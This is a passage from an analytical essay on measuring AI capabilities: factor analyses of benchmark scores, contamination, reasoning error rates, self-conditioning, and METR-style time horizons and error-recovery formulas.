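Most developers of leading commercial models keep parameter counts secret, so researchers who study those models usually adjust for release date instead. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and measured capability across 757 models. It notes that almost any competent measure of capability would also correlate strongly with date.

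Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had results on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and kept the residuals, which are how far each model scored above or below the line for its date. Date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. The first component of the residuals still accounted for 77% of their variance, and the correlations between all ten pairs of benchmarks were positive, averaging 0.71.

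This fall can be modest even when date explains much of each score, because controlling for date reduces both the variation the benchmarks share and the total variation in each. Partial correlation compares what remains of the two. In an invented example with similar numbers, two benchmarks correlate at 0.88 and date explains 60% of the variance in each. The partial correlation is (0.88 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.70.

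Before repeating the analysis on the July 2026 leaderboard data, Zhu decided to count a fall of at least 15 percentage points in the first factor's share of the common variance as a large effect of date. The share fell by 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval is wide, running from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each base model, the fall was 24 points. Parallel analysis still retained one factor after the adjustment, as it did in Krakauer's data.

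These results concern differences among models of similar age. A model that is better than its contemporaries at mathematics tends to be better at coding too. But the claim about general abilities is mainly about improvement over time, and subtracting the trend discards that improvement. Zhu makes the related point that release date is a proxy for everything that arrives with newer models, including real progress. The trend is weak evidence by itself, because any two things that rose steadily between 2019 and 2025 are correlated. Still, treating the part that date explains as if it were not ability would be a mistake.

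Krakauer also avoided the trend by analysing models from the same period together. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four later models. He reads this as the rise and fall of a general factor. In his account, developers all took the same approach until early 2024, training larger networks on more text, and then began to specialise in models that reason at length, use tools or concentrate on code.

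The 64% figure can't support any of this. Four models with unrelated scores on four tests would give a first component that explains nearly 60% of the variance on average, because so few points always line up to some extent by chance. Krakauer treats this last period as descriptive because the sample is too small for parallel analysis.

The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is less obviously due to chance, but chance could easily produce it with only seven or eight models. The average correlations behind the two figures are 0.90 and 0.73. With so few models, a difference of that size would not be unusual for a single pair of benchmarks. Averaging over six pairs makes the comparison only slightly more reliable, because the same models appear in every pair.

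Correlations between tests can also fall without specialisation. As models approach the top of a benchmark, their scores bunch together and random error makes up more of the remaining differences. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same ability, which varies among models with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each test adds random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The tests will correlate at 100 / (100 + 9), or 0.92. If the standard deviation of ability in the next group of models is only 5 points, the correlation drops to 25 / (25 + 9), or 0.74, although both tests still measure the same ability.

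Krakauer infers that models gain on one kind of task at the expense of another, because the correlations between benchmarks averaged −0.24 after he removed the first component. But that component is very nearly an equal sum of the five scores, so subtracting it makes each model's five remainders add up to about zero. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark then has to be below it on others. With five equally weighted benchmarks, the remaining correlations average −0.25 if the remainders all have the same variance, whether or not any skill interferes with another.

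The pattern of correlations around that average could still be meaningful. Competition mathematics and graduate science remained positively correlated (0.59), as did school arithmetic and coding (0.53), while school arithmetic and graduate science had a strong negative correlation (−0.80). Krakauer describes the first pair as reasoning and the second as execution. But the first pair is also harder, and scores on tests of similar difficulty tend to correlate because models reach the ceiling on them at about the same time. The correlation within the reasoning pair also fell from 0.92 in the period to March 2024 to 0.13 in the next period.

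He also found that the weights in the first component shifted when he added DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, and he interprets this as a change in what general ability consists of. Removing that model alone from the full sample shifts the weights by almost as much, so the shift may reflect DeepSeek V3 itself more than a change across the field.

Krakauer's samples are large enough to show that the correlations don't come entirely from older models being worse at everything. A single component stood out from random data in each of the two periods with seven or eight models, and again after he removed the trend. Establishing that the general factor has declined, or that a second dimension has existed since late 2024, would require many more models.

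### Shared training data and Thomson's sampling theory

Overlapping training data may also cause abilities to correlate. Models differ in how much of this data they were trained on and how well they learned it. A model that learned more of it will do better in chemistry, programming and law, even if the three subjects are otherwise unrelated. Data that affected every model equally would not produce a correlation, because correlations come from differences between models.

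Thomson's sampling theory, from 1916, makes this kind of explanation precise. Suppose the mind, or a language model, has a pool of 100 small abilities that vary independently and matter equally. Each test draws on some of them, and a score is the sum of the abilities that the test uses. The correlation between two tests then depends only on how many abilities they share:

*correlation = shared abilities / √(abilities in test A × abilities in test B)*

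If each test uses 60 of the 100 abilities, picked at random, any two tests will share about 36, because about 60% of the abilities in one will also be in the other. Their correlation will be about 36/60, or 0.6. With ten such tests, the first principal component would account for about 64% of the variance, even though none of the 100 abilities is general and no single cause produces the correlations.

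Factor analysis cannot distinguish one general ability from a large pool of small ones, however many correlations between scores it uses. When two tests use fractions *p* and *q* of the pool, their expected correlation is √p × √q, which is also what a single general factor with loadings of √p and √q would produce.

The ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* all had loadings above 0.76 on a single factor. In Thomson's scheme, each benchmark would have to use at least 58% of the pool of abilities. That is hard to believe if the abilities are as narrow as knowing a trigonometric identity or the syntax of a database query, but easier to believe if they are things like following instructions or keeping track of a quantity over several steps. If the pool is made up of abilities that most tests need, though, Thomson's account differs little from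 one with a few general abilities.

Narrow abilities could still explain the loadings if those abilities varied together. A larger network trained on more text presumably learns more identities and more syntax at once, which would make tests correlate even if they drew on few of the same abilities. The adjustments for size and date therefore matter to Thomson's theory too. The paper on the ten benchmarks suggests, more simply, that many of today's benchmarks may measure the same thing. Training a model in a single domain and seeing which other scores rise is a stronger test of all these accounts than any further analysis of leaderboards.

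### Developer effort

Researchers can look up a model's release date, but nobody outside the company that built it knows how the company divided its work among skills. Krakauer notes that developers know the popular benchmarks and optimise for them, which creates a feedback loop that psychological testing doesn't normally have. If richer developers do more of this on every benchmark, a dominant factor will appear even if skills improve together only because of developers' choices, and not because they depend on a shared ability.

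Training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, is the closest public substitute for a measure of developer effort. It doesn't show how the developer allocated that total. Among the 58 models for which Zhu had compute estimates, adjusting for date alone lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 percentage points, while adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu thinks date and compute overlap because later models are also larger. The results also give some idea of how much these shares vary in small samples.

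Selective publication may also distort the scores. Kearns cites evidence that selective reporting distorted the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers, and he suggests that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests. Such selection would probably weaken a general factor. Suppose a company releases a model only if its mathematics and coding scores total at least 120. Any released model that is weak in mathematics must then be strong in coding, so the correlation between the two scores will be lower among released models than among all the models the company trained.

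Burnham proposes checking whether scores on a test that developers could not have prepared for follow the general factor, which would help here too. It would be useful to compare that test with a popular benchmark left out of the factor's calculation. If the factor predicted scores on both about equally well, targeted preparation could hardly be the main source of the factor. If it predicted much higher scores on the new test than models got, that would suggest preparation had inflated the popular scores.

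### Contamination

Contamination occurs when benchmark questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data, so that the model can remember an answer without working it out. If a model would solve a fraction *s* of the questions honestly and has memorised a fraction *m* of all the questions, its expected score is

*score = s + m × (1 − s)*

assuming that it memorised easy and hard questions equally often. Take three invented models that can each honestly solve 40% of the questions on every test. If they have memorised none, a quarter and a half of the questions, they will score 40%, 55% and 70% on every test. The scores correlate perfectly across tests although the models have the same ability.

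Contamination raises the correlations between benchmarks only if it affects the same models on many benchmarks at once. This is plausible, because a developer who filters training data carelessly will let in questions from many tests, and newer web text contains more discussion of all the older tests. Contamination confined to one benchmark lowers the correlations, because it adds differences between models that the other benchmarks do not share.

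Kearns argues that the errors of individual benchmarks should tend to cancel out when researchers combine many of them. This is true of errors that are independent across benchmarks, such as mistakes in one answer key. But if a model's training data contained the answers to every test, its average score would be inflated too.

Zhu reports a check that uses a price index built from benchmark scores. Dropping the benchmarks flagged as contaminated left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but changed the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. Contamination might therefore distort estimates of the field's rate of progress while leaving the order of the models intact. The stable ranking is limited evidence that the order is unaffected, because the two rankings share most of their data, and dropping the flagged benchmarks would not reveal whether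 the remaining ones had also leaked.

A more direct method is to rewrite the questions. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, changed models' scores considerably. If a model does much worse on rewritten questions of equal difficulty, part of its original score probably came from memory or from superficial features of the wording. A factor analysis of the rewritten tests would show how much of the general factor remains without that help, although a model could still have learned the type of question from its training data.

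### Adding people to the scale

The test-takers so far have all been language models with similar histories. People make a useful comparison because they have no parameter count or release date and were not trained on internet data. A Bayesian extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index, published in September 2026, fits the models' scores together with scores from nine groups of people, ranging from average adults to committees of experts.

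Human and model scores don't fit on a single ability scale, because on such a scale whoever has more ability should do better on every benchmark. Average people score about 60% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and nearly 100% on a test of predicting simple physical events from a picture. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, even highly skilled people trained in other fields score 22%, slightly below random guessing. Many models show the opposite pattern, scoring poorly on the puzzles and very well in science.

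The extended index therefore gives every test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has four positive loadings, λ₁ to λ₄, a difficulty δ and a guessing level *g*:

*expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − δ)*

A Bayesian calculation starts from assumptions, called priors, about which values are plausible, then uses the scores to narrow those values to a range for each ability.

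Its developers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each one. For Fluid Intelligence, these are the abstract puzzles and the physical predictions. For Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning, they are questions in biology, chemistry and other sciences, together with FrontierMath. For Agentic Capabilities, they are long tasks such as software engineering and remote freelance work, and for Legacy QA, they are older question-answering tests that models have largely mastered. FrontierMath, which tests advanced mathematics, is grouped with the science questions rather than the puzzles, which would fit the idea that success on hard mathematics depends partly on knowledge as well as on reliable reasoning.

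The formula adds the abilities together, so a strong skill can make up for a weak one. Psychometricians call such a statistical model compensatory. In a non-compensatory model, the task needs every skill at once, and the chance of success is the product of separate probabilities for each skill. The choice matters most for test-takers with uneven skills. In an invented example, a task draws on two skills. One language model exceeds the requirement by 1 unit on both, while another exceeds it by 3 units on the first skill and falls short by 1 on the second. If the skills compensate, both language models have a total of 2 and an 88% chance of success. If the task needs both skills, the balanced one succeeds 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73) and the uneven one only 26% (0.95 × 0.27).

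A long proof seems closer to the second kind of task, because wide knowledge of the literature cannot make up for a false step. The index's developers tried a non-compensatory version, but repeated runs of the calculation did not converge. A compromise between the two types converged only under heavy constraints and predicted scores less well. This is weak evidence that skills compensate for one another, because the data are benchmark averages over hundreds of questions, which hide the skills each question required.

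The four-axis version predicted scores left out of the calculation far better than a single scale did. The developers added up the logarithms of the probabilities that each version gave to the actual scores, and the four-axis total was higher by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33. The total for a three-axis version was about 190 below the four-axis total. The single scale was bound to do worse, though, because it also had to fit the human scores that had motivated the extra axes. The gain therefore doesn't show how many axes the language models would need without the human scores.

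The data are also sparse. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The developers therefore added a strict rule that, for example, experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and a committee is at least as good as any one of its members. Runs began to produce the same axes only after the developers added a second prior, which nudges the estimated abilities of each new release in a model family above those of the previous release, and by more when the gap between releases is longer.

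The second prior is reasonable for filling gaps, but it builds release date into the estimates of all four abilities. If those estimates then rise together over time, part of the rise comes from the prior, so the index isn't independent evidence that the abilities improve together.

The developers extended the trend of the previous 18 months to forecast when the best models would overtake each group of people. They estimated that models had already passed every human group on the science axis. They attribute this more to breadth of recall than to research skill. On the agentic axis, models were reaching the level of skilled generalists in about September 2026 and would pass committees of experts by mid-2027. On fluid intelligence, models were probably above average people and would reach individual experts by spring 2027 and the best human performers by mid-2028. The developers made no forecast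 for Legacy QA because nobody had given those old tests to the latest models.

These dates come from six of the ten runs. The other four fit the scores equally well but place the human groups differently, mainly on the agentic axis. In those four runs, models were about to overtake every human group at agentic work but were still behind average people in fluid intelligence.

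## Measuring how often reasoning goes wrong

Researchers can't tell from benchmark scores alone whether a low step error rate produces the general factor. They have to measure the rate directly and compare it across different kinds of work. First they have to decide what counts as a step and as a mistake.

### Counting mistakes

The most direct method is to read a model's written solution and mark each step as right or wrong. This works for almost any task, from algebra to contract law, and it shows what kind of mistake the model made. But it is slow, and readers may disagree. Researchers also have to choose how large a step is. A model that makes a mistake in 1% of lines makes at least one in about 10% of ten-line passages, so an error rate means little unless researchers say what they counted as a step.

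Checking only final answers takes less work, but it misses mistakes that cancel out. Suppose a model has to add 17, 28 and 35. It writes that 17 + 28 = 46, which is one too many, and then that 46 + 35 = 80, which is one too few. The answer is correct although both steps are wrong. A model can also guess the answer, or remember it and write a faulty justification.

Another method uses tasks in which a program can calculate the correct state after every step, such as keeping a running total. No one has to judge whether each step is correct, but few real tasks are like this. For such tasks, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines step accuracy as the share of steps in which the model updates its state correctly, whether or not the state was right beforehand. If the total should be 10 but the model has 12, and it then adds 5 and writes 17, the step counts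 as correct, so the earlier mistake is counted only once. Taken literally, the definition also counts a correction as a mistake. If the model wrote 15 instead, the total would be right again, but the step would count as wrong because 12 plus 5 is 17.

Researchers can also infer the error rate from how success falls as tasks get longer. This method needs only a record of successes and failures and some measure of task length, so it suits realistic work that has no obvious steps. It misses every mistake that the model corrected or that did not affect the outcome. The estimate also depends on the formula used to relate mistakes to task length.

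### From step accuracy to horizon length

The simplest formula assumes that a model gets each step right with the same probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that any mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing *H* steps is then *p* multiplied by itself *H* times. The horizon length is the number of steps at which this chance equals a chosen success rate *s*:

*p^H = s*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *H × ln(p) = ln(s)*, and therefore

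*H = ln(s) / ln(p)*

| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 45 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

When accuracy is close to 100%, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The same improvement in accuracy therefore adds far more steps when accuracy is already high. Going from 99% to 99.5% adds 69 steps, but going from 80% to 80.5% adds only about a tenth of a step.

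For a horizon to keep doubling from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, step accuracy has to rise from 50% to about 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. A benchmark of short questions would show progress slowing down, even as the length of task the model could finish grew exponentially. This is the illusion in Sinha and colleagues' title. The formula also shows how a general improvement might look like a new specialised skill. On a task of 200 steps, a model with 99% step accuracy would succeed 13% of the time, and one with 99.9% would succeed 82% of the time.

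All three assumptions can fail. If a model repairs half of its mistakes, its horizon is about twice what its step accuracy implies. If one mistake makes others more likely, the formula gives a horizon that is too short, because the later mistakes lower average step accuracy but occur in tasks that the first mistake has already ruined. Sinha and colleagues use the assumptions only to build intuition, and their experiments show one way real models violate them.

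### A task that supplies the knowledge and the plan

A model might fail at a long task because it doesn't know what to do, or because it knows what to do but makes a mistake while doing it. Sinha and colleagues designed a task to isolate the second kind, which they call a failure of execution. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, they gave the model one word, and it had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The dictionary provided all the knowledge the model needed, and the sequence of words provided the plan. The wide range of numbers made it unlikely that one mistake would cancel out another.

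They tested seven openly available models from two families, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion), with 100 runs each. The models had to answer without writing out any working. All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model, the largest Qwen3, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Under the formula, a horizon of 15 implies a constant step accuracy of about 95.5%, clearly lower than the model's accuracy on the first turn. Accuracy on individual turns did decline as the task went on.

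Larger models in each family lasted longer, and the benefit of size showed no sign of running out, though four sizes at most are too few to establish a law. Large models' greater capacity to store knowledge, which researchers often use to explain their advantage, can't be the reason here. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger network may contain redundant circuits whose errors average out. They tried to imitate this by sampling several answers from a smaller model and taking the most common one, but this helped only slightly.

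Larger models did better on the arithmetic task, as we would expect if they were more reliable in general. But this one task cannot show that the same reliability carries over to proofs or legal work.

The researchers also tested the components of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers. When they had to add given numbers to a running total, accuracy fell slowly over time, and it fell faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The difficulty is apparently in keeping track of a changing total while doing something else. A model can therefore have a far lower error rate on an operation tested alone than on the same operation within a longer task.

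The researchers counted answers in the wrong format as errors, so some of the recorded failures weren't mistakes in arithmetic. These format errors occurred in roughly a tenth of samples. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had more of them because it wrote out its working, which was forbidden, in the space reserved for the answer.

### Self-conditioning

Accuracy might decline because the conversation has grown long, or because it contains many of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a set containing a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured the model's accuracy on turn 100.

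When all the earlier answers were correct, any loss of accuracy had to come from length. The smaller models lost some accuracy, but three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. When the history contained wrong answers, the large models also became less accurate, and their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers grew. Sinha and colleagues use the term "self-conditioning" for this effect, in which past errors make new ones more likely.

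They suggest that self-conditioning comes from pretraining, where a text full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another one. The same tendency helps the model follow good examples in a prompt.

The result is unlikely to come from some models detecting the planted errors and restoring the true total, which the definition of accuracy would count as a mistake. In a separate test, large models that answered directly couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once, so they could hardly have recalculated a total from a hundred turns.

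It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues examined failed attempts, annotated by other researchers, on three benchmarks for AI agents (models that take actions over many steps). They judged that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). They warn that the correctness of a step is subjective in such tasks. The annotations also covered only failures, so they don't measure how often an agent repeated its mistakes and still succeeded.

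### Thinking before answering

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that used thinking, the extended reasoning that reinforcement learning trains a model to write before it answers. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Or the models may have been less influenced by earlier turns because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation. In the reasoning they wrote, the models did not refer to their previous answers. Another test gives some support to the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. In that test, a Gemma 3 model without thinking did much better when it was given only the most recent turns.

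Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when asked to reason step by step. Asking them to recheck their earlier totals helped at first, but the extra text soon exceeded their context limit. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved with rechecking, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while doing it.

Thinking had an even larger effect when models received all the words at once and reported only the final total. The researchers looked for the longest list each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no tested model managed more than six words. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Under the horizon formula, these lengths imply an uncorrected mistake about once in 540 steps for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about once in 10,000 for GPT-5.

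These scores are out of date because developers have replaced all four models. They were also imprecise because the researchers could run each leading model only 20 to 50 times. Sampling error alone could change a length by a factor of perhaps two, which is too little to explain GPT-5's fivefold lead over the next model.

The task has a weakness, because a network could in principle learn to add a list of numbers in parallel instead of step by step. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are thought to require sequential work, and found a similar pattern. Without written reasoning, the models failed to multiply even two matrices, and thinking improved their performance substantially.

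### METR's time horizon

The steps in debugging a program are hard to count, so the time horizon measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. METR, the nonprofit that calculates the time horizon, describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Models usually attempt each task six times, and a program scores the results.

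For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success *P* to the human time *t*:

*ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × log₂(t)*

Here α reflects how well the model does overall, and β is how much its log odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. At 50% success the log odds are zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). In an invented example with α = 4.2, β = 0.6 and time in minutes, the 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The 80% horizon is about 26 minutes, and the model would complete an eight-hour task 24% of the time.

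A time horizon of two hours doesn't mean that a model works alone for two hours, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count a large amount of separable work as a long task. It would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, adding 2,000 numbers isn't a long task, so Sinha and colleagues' horizons and METR's measure rather different things.

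Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills and knowledge needed for single steps. If so, a falling rate of unrepaired mistakes could explain much of the time horizon's growth.

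### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord made this idea precise. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time that a task requires. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, this chance is the hazard. A constant hazard makes success decline like the radioactivity of an isotope:

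*P = 0.5^(t / half-life)*

The half-life is the 50% time horizon. Its formula is the earlier horizon formula with minutes in place of steps, so it doesn't depend on how anyone divides the task into steps. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 50% of one-day tasks would complete 25% of two-day tasks. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

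Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fit about as well as METR's own curves, despite having one adjustable number instead of two. He presented this as suggestive and called for a formal statistical comparison. His account would also explain why the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same pace, because halving the hazard doubles both.

If Ord is right, a single number describes how reliably an agent performs on these tasks, which sounds a lot like a general factor. But the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon gives some reason for doubt. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considers this within the margin of error of the predicted 0.32. For GPT-5, the horizons were 25 and 137 minutes, a ratio of only 0.18, according to METR figures that the forum user tdo (2025) quotes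 in *tdko's Shortform*.

Other survival curves allow the hazard to change during a task. The Weibull curve adds an exponent κ to Ord's formula:

*P = 0.5^((t / horizon)^κ)*

The hazard is constant when κ is 1. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the early part is less likely to fail later. A κ of about 0.67 reproduces both of GPT-5's horizons. The table shows the horizons each curve implies at other success rates. The constant-hazard curve uses only the 50% horizon, and the other two pass through both published values.

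| Curve for GPT-5 | 99% success | 80% success | 50% success | 25% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 2 minutes | 44 minutes | 137 minutes | 4.6 hours |
| Weibull | 14 seconds | 25 minutes | 137 minutes | 6.5 hours |
| METR's logistic curve | 29 seconds | 25 minutes | 137 minutes | 8.8 hours |

The curves differ most at very high reliability, where data are scarcest. According to a METR note by one of the time horizon's creators, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and almost all of them would have to be free of errors. If errors in the test made 2% of the tasks impossible, every model's 99% horizon would appear to be zero. METR's 80% horizon also isn't fully independent of its 50% horizon, according to the same note, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. The low ratio for GPT-5 therefore depends partly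 on the shape of that curve.

### Tasks of the same length are not equally hard

Ord points out that a falling hazard also appears if each task has its own constant hazard and some tasks are harder than others, so it doesn't necessarily mean that agents become more reliable as they work. For example, an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 8 hours on the other half would complete 58% of one-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. If the hazard were constant and the same for every task, an agent that completed 58% of one-hour tasks would complete only about 1% of eight-hour tasks.

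People's results on METR's tasks show a similar pattern. Their success rate was about 50% on 1.5-hour tasks and still above 20% on 12-hour tasks. A constant hazard would predict 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, so he understates how far people depart from the constant-hazard curve. People may be better at repairing their mistakes, or the average may combine people of different abilities.

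METR's repeated runs give more direct evidence that tasks differ in their risk of failure. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If every task of that length carried the same risk, GPT-5 would succeed about half the time on each. In six runs, it would then succeed every time on only about one task in 64 and fail every time on about one in 64.

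Most of the variation at this length therefore comes from which task GPT-5 attempts, and much less from random slips. This is evidence against the idea that a single error rate explains success on long tasks. Repeated failure on the same task suggests that the model lacks a particular skill or piece of knowledge, as one would expect in the contingent world. It could also mean that the model has one general ability and the task requires more of it than other tasks of the same length do.

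Task difficulty also doesn't rise steadily with length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve shared by all the models, and allowed each task to be harder or easier than others of its length. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside this range, difficulty rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates also predicted held-out results better than a version of METR's method.

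Longer tasks may contain harder steps as well as more of them. Harder steps would make success fall faster with length than a constant hazard predicts, while differences between tasks of the same length would make it fall more slowly. These effects could partly cancel out and produce something close to Ord's curve even if no task had a constant hazard, and success rates alone can't separate them.

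Data from real work also suggest that the hazard varies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the hazard were constant, doubling the length should have reduced success from 46% to about 21%. Success also differed greatly by kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

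Length may not predict success at all on some tasks. The METR note reports that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly reflect the hours involved. It also reports that time horizons were similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons across several domains, which may be because models became more reliable everywhere or because developers worked on every domain. But a model's error rate clearly differs between domains.

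### The longest horizons

METR's measurements have become less reliable for the latest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

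To estimate a 50% horizon accurately, METR needs many tasks that a model completes about half the time. The strongest models succeed at most of the existing tasks, and there are few long ones, so a handful of results can change the estimate a lot. In the invented example with β = 0.6, raising a model's success rate on the longest tasks from 60% to 73% would double its horizon, and with ten such tasks, that is about one more success.

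The human times are uncertain too. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR lacked enough valid timings for 29% of the tasks in its suite and used an expert's estimate instead. These estimates are more common for long tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

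The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves their rate of growth unchanged. An error confined to the longest tasks would be more serious, because it could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025. The METR note credits this point to Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author.

Even accurate horizons might be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, argues that OpenAI's internal results show much shorter horizons than METR's chart would suggest, and slower growth. OpenAI's success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, well below METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 eight months earlier. But the tasks differ in ways that would produce a gap. METR's tasks have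 clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than experienced staff.

METR changed its tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new evaluations of public models on work related to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

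Judgement is hard to assess with any of these measures of error. No program can calculate the correct state of a half-finished evaluation design, and a model could carry out every step of a bad design correctly. A lower step error rate would help the model finish the design, but would not necessarily improve the idea behind it.

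## Measuring recovery from errors

A model that makes mistakes can still finish a long task if it repairs them in time. Suppose it makes a mistake in a step with probability *e* and later repairs that mistake with probability *r*. The fatal error rate is then

*fatal error rate = e × (1 − r)*

and it replaces the plain error rate in the horizon formula:

*H = ln(s) / ln(1 − e × (1 − r))*

If *e* is 2% and *r* is 50%, the fatal error rate is 1% and the model has a 50% horizon of about 69 steps. Raising *r* to 90% extends the horizon to about 346 steps, although the model still makes mistakes at the same rate. Raising *r* from 90% to 95% would double the horizon.

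| Mistakes per 100 steps | Share repaired | Fatal error rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 2% | 34 steps |
| 2 | 50% | 1% | 69 steps |
| 2 | 90% | 0.2% | 346 steps |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.2% | 346 steps |
| 0.2 | None | 0.2% | 346 steps |

The models in the last three rows would each finish 82% of 100-step tasks and 37% of 500-step tasks. One makes ten times as many mistakes as another, but success depends only on the rate of fatal errors, which is the same for all three. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the models by their final results, however many they collect. They have to count the mistakes in each run, or insert mistakes and observe how the model responds.

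The formula leaves out the harm that checking can do. If a model changes correct steps into wrong ones with probability *f*, the fatal error rate rises by (1 − *e*) × *f*. With *e* at 2%, *r* at 90% and *f* at 1%, the horizon drops from 346 steps to 58. A model that repaired only half its mistakes but never changed a correct step would have a longer horizon.

### Detecting, locating and correcting a mistake

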